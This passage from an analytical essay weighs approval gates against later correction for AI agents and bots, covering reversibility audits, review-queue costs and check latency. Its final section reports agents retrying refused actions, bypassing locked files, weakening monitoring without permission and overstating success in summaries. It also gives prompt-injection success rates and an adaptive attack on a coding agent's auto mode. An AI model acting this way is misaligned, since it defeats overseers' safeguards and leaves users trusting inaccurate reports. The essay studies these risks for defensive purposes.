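An operator who can't delete the copies of a post can still publish a correction. Vanlightly mentions a method from data systems that leaves a wrong entry in place and adds a later entry to retract it. A bot's operator could similarly replace a deleted post with a notice, so that someone who finds a screenshot and looks for the source learns that the post was wrong.

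### How much of agents' work is reversible

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear irreversible, which is the best figure available. If that is right, an operator could let nearly all actions run and check in advance only the few that can't be undone.

A small share of actions can affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 actions would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.992^50) of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, which would make the share of affected tasks lower overall but much higher in those settings.

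The figure may also be wrong, because a single call often doesn't show whether anyone can undo it. Railway's deletion command looked the same before and after the company added its 48-hour delay. Nothing in Grigorev's command showed that it would delete the backups too, or that Amazon had another copy. *Revisable by Design* proposes calculating a reversibility ratio for each task in advance from the tools it uses, but this would have the same problem unless somebody had checked what each tool does.

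A convincing audit would test recovery by attempting it. The auditors would draw a random sample of real actions from several kinds of work, repeat them in a copy of the system, and try to undo them. Some attempts should come an hour after the action, some a day after and some two weeks after, because undoing can get harder as histories expire and other people build on the changed state. For each attempt, the auditors would record whether it worked, how long it took, what was lost and whose help it needed. *Always-On Agents* suggests similar measures and also recommends deliberately introducing faults, such as half-finished changes.

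This method doesn't work for emails and payments, because nobody can test in advance how a stranger will respond. The auditors would have to follow up real mistakes to find out how many recipients deleted the message or returned the money. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, verified 344 cases of damage by agents up to May 2026, but public incident lists like this are a poor substitute because an agent's mistake is more likely to become public if it was hard to repair.

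Auditors would learn the most from testing the actions that a model has classed as reversible. In a sample of a million calls, an estimate of 0.8% irreversible means that the model classed 8,000 as irreversible and 992,000 as reversible. If the auditors tried to undo 1,000 of those 992,000 and failed with 10, that would imply about 9,900 more irreversible actions in the full sample, making the true total more than double the estimate.

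An operator can run a small version of this test without outside auditors. Since the deletion, Grigorev's system has built a new database from the latest backup every night and run a query on it to check that the data is there.

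## What waiting for approval costs

A gate has drawbacks even when all its decisions are right. Actions are delayed, someone has to review them, and people may not attempt some work because it would have to wait. The earlier comparisons left out this last drawback because they assumed that people and agents would propose the same actions with or without a gate.

### Wikipedia's review queue

The best evidence on publishing comes from Tran and colleagues' study of 17 Wikipedia editions that began reviewing edits by newcomers and people without accounts before making them public.

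The researchers compared the 12 months before each edition made the change with the 12 months after it. They fitted one trend line to the monthly figures before the change and another to those after it, then measured the jump between the two. Some editions receive far more edits than others, so the results are in standard deviations, which measure how much each edition's monthly figures varied over the two years.

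Among users without accounts, bad edits that the public could see (those an editor later reversed) fell by 1.78 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, since a number that held steady for a year, dropped overnight and then held steady again would have fallen by 2 standard deviations. Some reduction was certain, though, because an edit that a reviewer rejects never becomes visible.

Users without accounts also made 0.63 standard deviations fewer edits. If an edition normally received 10,000 such edits a month, with a standard deviation of 1,000, it would have lost about 630 a month. Tran and colleagues write that this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. But the p-value in their table is 0.003, below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the drop may be better supported than they suggest.

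The other effects were small. Newcomers who registered accounts made about as many first edits as before. The share of edits that editors reversed hardly changed, so there is little sign that review taught people to make better edits. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return for a second session.

The study could have missed moderate effects. In simulations, it had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations. The estimated fall in edits by all users was 0.32, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 0.73 to a rise of about 0.09. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but an edition could still have lost a noticeable number of contributions.

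The study also had no comparison group of editions that didn't make the change, so its estimate of review's effect includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. The editions introduced the system on different dates, so a single coincidence is a less likely explanation.

Waiting times for contributors vary widely. German Wikipedia has 19,994 users who can review edits, and they deal with nearly all held edits within 24 hours. The median wait there for users without accounts is two hours. Russian Wikipedia has 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. That is over 150 times as long as the German wait, although German Wikipedia has only about eight times as many reviewers.

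A simple model of a queue shows how this can happen. If edits arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and reviewers can handle μ per hour, the average time until a decision is

1 / (μ − λ)

If reviewers can check 100 edits an hour, the average time from submission to decision is 6 minutes when 90 edits arrive each hour and an hour when 99 arrive. When 110 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 10 every hour.

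Most other editions didn't follow the German example. In the discussions that Tran and colleagues read, editors agreed that review kept harmful edits out of sight, but some pointed out that German Wikipedia has tens of thousands of volunteers to do it. The software was also hard to configure and poorly maintained, and it didn't notify contributors when a reviewer approved or rejected their edits. Technical problems and high staffing costs led to a moratorium on new adoptions in April 2017, after 24 editions had adopted the system.

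### Post approval in Facebook groups

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, studied 233,402 Facebook groups in 2021. In 8,767 of them, the leaders started requiring approval for members' posts. The leaders of the other groups did not change their moderation settings.

Leaders tended to turn on approval when a group was getting harder to manage. In the four weeks before the change, these groups grew faster and received more comments than similar groups. Reported and deleted posts rose sharply around the day approval began.

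To estimate the effects, the researchers paired groups that adopted approval with groups that didn't, matching them on size, activity and moderation up to the hour of the change.

| Average for groups that adopted approval | Before | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published per day | About 80 | About 30 |
| Comments per post | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Comments per day | 402 | 233 |
| Share of posts that members reported | 0.75% | 0.10% |

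By the fourth week, members were submitting about 58 posts a day. So of the roughly 50 daily posts that disappeared, members had stopped submitting about 22, and leaders hadn't published the other 28. Leaders typically approved about 63% of submissions.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues plausibly interpret the extra comments and fewer reports as signs of better posts. But each post would also get more attention because there were fewer posts, and total discussion fell by about 40%. Members had reported under 1% of posts before the change, so nobody would probably have reported most of the posts that disappeared. Leaders may have had other reasons to reject them, such as repetition.

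The average leader spent no more time in the group after four weeks than before, but groups that adopted approval tended to appoint more leaders. Moderation tools took up about 45% of leaders' time, up from 25%. Leaders spent more time overall in the largest groups and less in small ones.

The study followed the groups for only four weeks after the change, and some might have calmed down anyway. It also doesn't show whether the posts that members stopped submitting were good or bad.

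### When machines fill the queue

The loss of edits on Wikipedia is a poor guide to how an approval gate would affect an operator of posting bots, because waiting may discourage people from contributing but doesn't discourage bots. The delay can still make a bot's post less useful, for example if the conversation it replies to has already ended.

A bot's persistence is worse for reviewers. In the Facebook groups, members' reluctance to post cut submissions from about 80 a day to 58. Bots would have kept submitting 80 a day and could easily submit 8,000. In the queue model, 8,000 a day would turn a short wait into an ever-growing backlog unless the site limited submissions or added reviewers.

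Software companies already have a version of this problem with pull requests, or proposed code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

By April 2026, it had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved twice as many without commenting. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

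Changes that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than the same author's other changes in the same month. This comparison adjusts for the size of each change but not fully for its complexity.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, so thinner review apparently caused no sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems, which may take longer to appear.

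Adding reviewers would reduce the load, but companies disagree about whether people should review all this code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some see human review as the bottleneck, while others want a person accountable at every step. StrongDM takes the first view to the point of forbidding human code review in its instructions to agents.

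### Fewer interruptions for coding agents

A permission prompt stops the agent until the user answers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because one measures working time and the other counts stops.

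How long an agent waits for approval depends mostly on whether the user is there to answer. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have stopped the agent 720 times. If the user answered each request in 10 seconds, the agent would wait two hours in total. If the average answer took 10 minutes because the user was in meetings or at lunch, it would wait 120 hours. With Auto-review, only three requests reached a person, so at 10 minutes each the agent would wait half an hour.

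Developers may not start long jobs if they expect an agent to stop for approval soon after they leave. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that an agent had worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, and that only auto mode made this possible. At Gusto, another software company, work across several projects used to stall while agents waited for access to folders.

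Anthropic chose to publish these accounts from satisfied customers, so they don't show how much work approval prompts prevent in general. Automated review can also leave an agent waiting overnight. Anthropic says auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, about 10% of one team's sessions included at least one block.

Some of these users still want to approve certain actions themselves. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They apparently accept the delay to avoid mistakes that someone else would see.

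### Do the agents' users get more done?

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't specify whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier work. If it compared them with other users, the difference may come partly from who chose auto mode rather than from the mode itself.

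He and his colleagues show how large such differences can be. At the company they studied, early adopters of AI tools were submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers even before they adopted the tools. Crediting the tools with this whole gap would have been a serious mistake.

The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Output per developer roughly doubled across the company, but they estimated that developers' own adoption and use of AI raised it to only about 1.5 times the earlier level. Even this estimate could be too high, because productive developers may use the tools more. Applied to auto mode, the same method would still be unreliable for a developer who switched it on just before starting a large project.

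Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 offers a better way to measure the effect of auto mode, because Enterprise customers still had to opt in. A comparison of how output changed among Enterprise and other customers would include many people who got auto mode without choosing it. The two groups do different work, but earlier data would show whether their output had been following similar trends.

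More pull requests also may not mean more useful work. If each takes 20 minutes to review, a developer who submits 25 in a month instead of 20 adds 100 minutes to colleagues' workload.

### When stopping saves time

A stop can save time if it catches a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes during multi-step tasks. The participants either checked the work only at the end or also confirmed it at a few intermediate points. They finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

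This is because people had to find the first error, correct it and then redo everything after it. But checking too often is tedious. One participant in an earlier part of the study would have preferred to do the whole task alone.

Zhou and colleagues built a model to choose the best times to check. A simpler version gives the main idea. Suppose a check takes c seconds, each step takes s seconds, and each step has a small chance e of going wrong. If the user checks every k steps, an error means redoing about k/2 steps on average. The expected time lost per step is then

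c/k + e × s × k/2

which is smallest when k = √(2c / (e × s)). If checks and steps both take 20 seconds and 5% of steps go wrong, the user should check about every 6 steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, every 20 steps is enough.

Agents have become much more reliable since this study, so intermediate checks probably save less time now. The formula also counts only the time spent redoing work. If the next step is to email a customer, checking first may be worthwhile even when it makes the task slower.

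### How long an automated check takes

Automated reviewers add much less delay than an absent user, but how much depends on how much the reviewer has to write before it decides. *AgentWall* (2026) uses fixed rules and no model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a model that answers only "allow" or "block". The models in *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) write more, and the one in *SAFETY SENTRY* can also ask the user a question. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a model to judge the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as deleting a file. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent revises its plan in response to the reviewer's objections, so the delay includes the extra planning.

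| Check | Average or typical delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules (*AgentWall*) | 0.0002 seconds per check |
| One-word verdict (*Persona Guardrail*) | 0.02–0.03 seconds per check |
| Longer written verdict (*StepGuard*) | 0.6 seconds per check |
| Verdict with a reason and sometimes a question (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.6 seconds per step |
| Judgment of a program's request (Joos and Pradel) | 3.3 seconds per model call |
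| Verdict plus a revised plan (*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*) | 5.1 seconds per step, and up to 24 |

The researchers used different models and computers, so small differences between rows mean little. But *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested several checks on agents in a simulated physical environment, found a similar pattern. The delay per task ranged from almost zero for fixed rules to 22.8 seconds for a system that reasoned about every action.

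The delay matters more when the agent is fast. StepGuard's checks took about 7% of total task time, whereas SAFETY SENTRY added 1.6 seconds to steps that otherwise took 3.75 seconds, an increase of 42%.

In the earlier comparison for coding agents, where each check took one second, a gate was worth adding if the damage per dangerous action exceeded about 25 minutes. If each check took 3.3 seconds, that threshold would rise to about 71 minutes. It would be much lower if the developer did something else while the agent waited.

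A gate can also avoid most of the delay by calling a model only for doubtful cases, which is why auto mode has a quick first stage. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model takes 1.2 seconds to judge an action, but simpler checks settle 96.9% of decisions, so the average delay for a whole task is 0.07 seconds.

Joos and Pradel's system depends on this even more. A typical coding task produced about 28,000 requests to the operating system, and the model judged fewer than eight of them. Fixed rules and saved decisions settled the others. Without those shortcuts, the model's judgments would have taken more than 25 hours per task.

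### Checking while the agent keeps working

Running the check in parallel with the work can also reduce the delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chatbot text. While the chatbot writes one sentence, a second model checks the text so far, and the user sees a sentence only after it passes.

When the chatbot had to stop writing for each check, the checks added 576 milliseconds. Running them in parallel reduced this to about 103 milliseconds, even when the chatbot wrote quickly. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, but the user saw nothing until the answer was complete. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), all the checking models also kept pace, on average, with the model writing the text.

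This works because nobody sees the unchecked sentence. An agent can likewise keep working during a check if its actions stay in a sandbox until the check finishes. The *AOSpec* system (2026) saves time by starting an agent's likely next actions early, but only when it can isolate and reverse their effects.

A parallel check can't stop an email the agent has already sent. The check can still save time if the software holds the email while the agent does other work, as Atomix does with booking confirmations. It then delays the task only if it takes longer than the other work, or if the agent needs the recipient's answer to continue.

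### Comparing output and harm in the same trial

Joos and Pradel came closest to measuring both the benefits and the drawbacks of a gate. They gave the same 85 coding tasks to an agent with no protection, one with their gate, and one with AgentSentinel, a monitor that checks what a program has just done and shuts it down if the result seems harmful. They also ran 340 versions of the tasks containing attacks, such as a tool that secretly deletes a system file.

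Without attacks, the unprotected agent took an average of 60 seconds and completed 71% of the tasks. The gated agent took 108 seconds and completed 73%, though the difference in completion rates could be chance. The gate cut the attack success rate from 99% to 11%.

With AgentSentinel, 34% of attacks succeeded. In 24 of them, the monitor shut down the program only after the full damage was done. AgentSentinel also added more than four times as much delay as the gate, because it called its model about 64 times per task. So reviewing actions afterwards isn't necessarily faster if the agent still has to wait for the reviewer.

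The test used planted attacks on short tasks with no people involved, so it doesn't measure how often a gate prevents harm in ordinary use or how much work people avoid because of it. Measuring these would take a trial with real users. A company could randomly assign developers to permission prompts, an automated reviewer, or an agent that acts freely and has its work reviewed later. All three groups should keep the gate for clearly irreversible actions, so that no one loses a live database because of the experiment.

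The company would have to assign each developer to one method for several weeks, rather than assign individual tasks. If it assigned tasks that developers had already chosen, it would miss the overnight jobs that people don't start when they expect to be interrupted. It should count the work still in use a month later and subtract the time everyone spent answering prompts, reviewing code and repairing damage. It could count harm with the same kind of blind random checks as a study of miss rates.

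Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose that agents acting freely cause serious harm in one task in 1,000, and that a gate prevents 80% of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 15,000 fully checked tasks in each group. About 15 tasks would cause serious harm in the free group and 3 in the gated group. The trial would need more tasks if it included several from each developer, because one developer's tasks tend to resemble each other. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, so a large AI company would have enough sessions. Paying people to check them would be harder.

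## How people and AI agents get around each kind of check

A check that catches ordinary mistakes may fail once a person or agent has a reason to get around it. Checks interrupt users' work, and users can get around them most easily, by turning them off. An agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. Outsiders plant instructions to make an agent work for them.

### Users who turn checks off

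As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, according to Anthropic. That share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of all users allowed every shell command, another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice, and fewer than 2% had only narrow rules.

Users began 25% of interactive sessions with checks off. If dangerous actions are as common in those sessions as in others, a gate that misses 17% of them when it is on will miss about 38% overall. Even a perfect gate would miss 25%. A company may therefore prevent more harm with a lenient gate that people leave on than with a strict one they turn off. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because permission prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip checks entirely.

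The June figures are from before auto mode became the default, so they don't measure how many people still avoid checks now that fewer prompts interrupt them.

Standing permissions are also a risk if the agent can change them, because it could grant itself more. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalog of design decisions for the software that runs agents, advises storing them where the agent can't write. It suggests showing users what a rule would cover when they create it.

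Later review is even easier to avoid, because a user only has to leave the record unopened. This is harder to measure than a disabled prompt, since the user doesn't change a setting. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that people reviewed fell without anyone having to disable a check. A company can refuse to accept unreviewed code, but the review then becomes a gate, because it has to happen before the code is accepted.

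### Agents that try again

When a gate blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal while it is still working on its task, so it can immediately try something else. A takedown comes after the action has had at least some effect. By then the agent may have finished the task and stopped running, with no reason to try again.

Immediate feedback can lead an agent to a safer method, as Trębacz and colleagues often saw with Codex. But the agent can also use the feedback to pursue the result the reviewer has just refused.

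Suppose each try has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n tries passes is

1 − 0.9^n

which is 27% for three tries, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. A gate that stops nine out of ten attempts therefore gives little protection against an agent that can keep trying.

Both Claude Code and Codex limit refusals for this reason:

| Product | Refusals in a row | Refusals in total | What happens at the limit |
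|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session | The user has to approve actions, or the process ends if it is running without a user |
| Codex | 3 | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn | The agent's current turn ends |

According to OpenAI's documentation, any result other than a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials. The larger limit is for denials scattered among approvals, but it allows more attempts.

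Real attempts aren't independent. The true chance of approval could be lower than the formula gives, because a reviewer that recognizes the agent's aim may refuse every version of an action. It could also be higher, because the reason for a refusal may help the agent choose its next attempt. Even an identical attempt might pass, since Claude Code's reviewer gave different verdicts on the same actions in different rounds of Yang and colleagues' tests.

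According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, it is an open question how many refusals are appropriate and whether models retry refused actions in another form. The paper recommends that a refusal message state who or what refused the action and confirm that it didn't happen, because a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. Better wording may discourage these but can't prevent them.

Agents have worked around restrictions in real use, as Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 in the same report as the false police tip.

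An agent may fail to recognize that a restriction is deliberate. In Lim and Neo's locked-file test, agents got past the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, when no written rule prohibited it. Many treated the lock as a fault to repair. With a rule in place, Kimi K3 still bypassed the lock in 13 of 100 sessions.

In one run, Kimi K3 tried six workarounds in response to errors from a locked file. A limit on a reviewer's refusals wouldn't necessarily have stopped it, because the errors didn't come from a reviewer.

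Tests may exaggerate this problem. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Lim and Neo's locked-file scenario was also artificial, although it began from real sessions.

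Evidence from real sessions suggests a much lower rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for cases where agents weakened monitoring or review without permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 public coding sessions but none in 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. The two groups may have used different models for different work, so the gap doesn't show which precautions helped.

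These rates can't be compared directly with Lim and Neo's, because most ordinary sessions probably never put a locked file in the agent's way.

Agents can also make later correction harder by describing their work misleadingly. Zhang found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions. In one example, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. In Lim and Neo's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra described removing a deliberate protection as a routine repair, so a user skimming the log could easily have missed the removal.

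Both examples could happen without any intent to hide something, and an inaccurate summary can mislead a reviewer whether or not it was meant to. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the incidents where Claude broke into real systems during security tests.

### Outsiders who plant instructions

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, measured how well coding agents resist planted instructions. It prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful attack could cause irreversible harm, such as theft of private data or financial fraud, and ran each scenario 10 times. Anthropic commissioned the test and published these results:

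| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The auto mode result shows more about the Claude models than about the gate. With checks off, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Auto-review was tested where attacks succeeded more often without checks, and it cut the success rate by about 69%.

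Zero successes in 720 tries would normally imply a true rate below about 0.4%, but the ten tries at each scenario are likely to resemble each other. If they were so similar that each of the 72 scenarios counted as only one try, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison. The test left out safeguards built into the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. More importantly, Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the system in use.

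Auto-review did better in OpenAI's own test, where Trębacz and colleagues report that it missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. OpenAI measured the reviewer's decisions, while Trajectory Labs measured whether an attack succeeded against the whole system, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also found that human and automated testers could mislead the reviewer in some cases.

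Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested whether Anthropic could improve its gate by studying successful attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of successful ones with recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting.

Apollo then ran a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

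The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging because it means that Anthropic did more than block the examples it had received. But the repair also opened a few new gaps, and an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. If 7 attacks in 100 always pass, an attacker who finds one of the 7 can keep using it until somebody improves the gate. (Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, where most harmful actions involve no attacker.)

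A gate's record can change quickly when an attacker targets it specifically. Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results on August 7, 2026. On August 27, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked about 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

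This doesn't contradict the earlier result. A success rate of zero in a test of 72 existing scenarios can't rule out a new kind of attack, so it guarantees little against an opponent who adapts.

### Reposting and new accounts

Outsiders can get around later correction by reposting what was removed or opening a new account after losing one. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) describe their study of people returning after bans as the first data-driven one.

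In September 2026, X removed an account with a long record of antisemitic posts, and the account's operator returned within a day under a new name, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *After X Ban, Antisemitic Operator Returns Within Day*. This is one case from a campaign group's own monitoring, so it doesn't show how often banned users return.

The best figures on what comes back after a takedown are for websites rather than posts. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) followed services that overload other people's websites for a fee. Authorities seized 48 of these services, and 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. In a second round they seized 11, and all of them came back, after a median of 42 hours.

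Takedowns evidently stopped some operators, since 23 of the original 48 never returned. The higher rate in the second round may partly reflect which operators were left, because nine of the 11 had already survived one seizure. A post is much easier to replace than a website, so reposting could be even faster.

An account ban is also less effective if the banned person can buy another account that already has an audience. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) tracked YouTube channels offered for sale and found that about 85% were still up after 200 days, although such sales probably break YouTube's rules. Of the channels that changed their content, 53% later showed material in policy-sensitive categories, though not all of it necessarily broke the rules.

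Removal can also fail to reduce the influence of a whole group. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) found that several clusters of vaccine-skeptical accounts gained a larger share of tweets about vaccines and spread more widely despite Twitter's removals. They might have grown more without those removals.

All of this evidence is about people. A hostile operator with posting bots could produce new versions much faster, and copies of each version can remain after the original is gone. A company that runs its own bot has an easier problem because it can pause the bot, as xAI did with Grok, instead of dealing with each post.

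### Which check weakens faster

Suppose an opponent submits many versions of one harmful post. If the only check is a gate that has an independent 17% chance of missing each version, the opponent stops once one passes, because it stays up. If moderators rely only on removal, they find every version but take an hour, so each version receives about 7% of the engagement it would have received if left up, based on the curve from the Facebook study. If both checks operate, the opponent submits every version, and each one that passes the gate stays up for an hour before moderators remove it.

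The table shows expected engagement as a share of what one unchecked post would receive, assuming each version attracts readers as if it were new.

| Versions submitted | Gate alone | Removal alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 74% | 13% |

Removing posts after publication works better at first than checking them beforehand, but it weakens faster when someone posts repeated versions. With removal alone, ten versions get ten times the engagement of one, while the harm that gets past a check before publication grows about fivefold. Using both works much better because an opponent has to pass the first check and then has only an hour before moderators remove the post.

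This comparison changes when the opponent learns. Once a version of a post passes the gate, its chance of passing again may rise from 17% to nearly 100%, and the opponent finds this out immediately. Moderators can also learn, because each version they remove may help them recognize the next. A gate that nobody updates will therefore probably weaken faster than removal, provided that moderators keep finding the posts. Removal loses this advantage when a single success does all the damage, as when a post reveals someone's medical diagnosis.

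The software that runs an agent can count its refused actions and stop it, which limits how many times the agent can try to get past a gate in a single session. An outsider can get around this limit by trying the same attack on many users. Once someone detects the attack, the company can use what it learns to update every user's gate. One way to detect it is to review actions after the gates have let them through.

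None of these studies tests both approaches against the same adaptive opponent. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks, and Apollo measured only one round of repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their retry limits, but not how often an agent gets a refused result another way or how many tries that takes. Those figures would show whether a limit of three refusals in a row is too high.

In a fair comparison, one group of testers would spend several weeks trying to get past a check that blocks actions before they take effect, and another group would spend the same time trying to get around a system that removes harmful actions afterwards. The defenders could improve each system as they learned about new attacks. Researchers would record the harm done each week, how long each repair took, and how much acceptable work the repairs blocked or removed.
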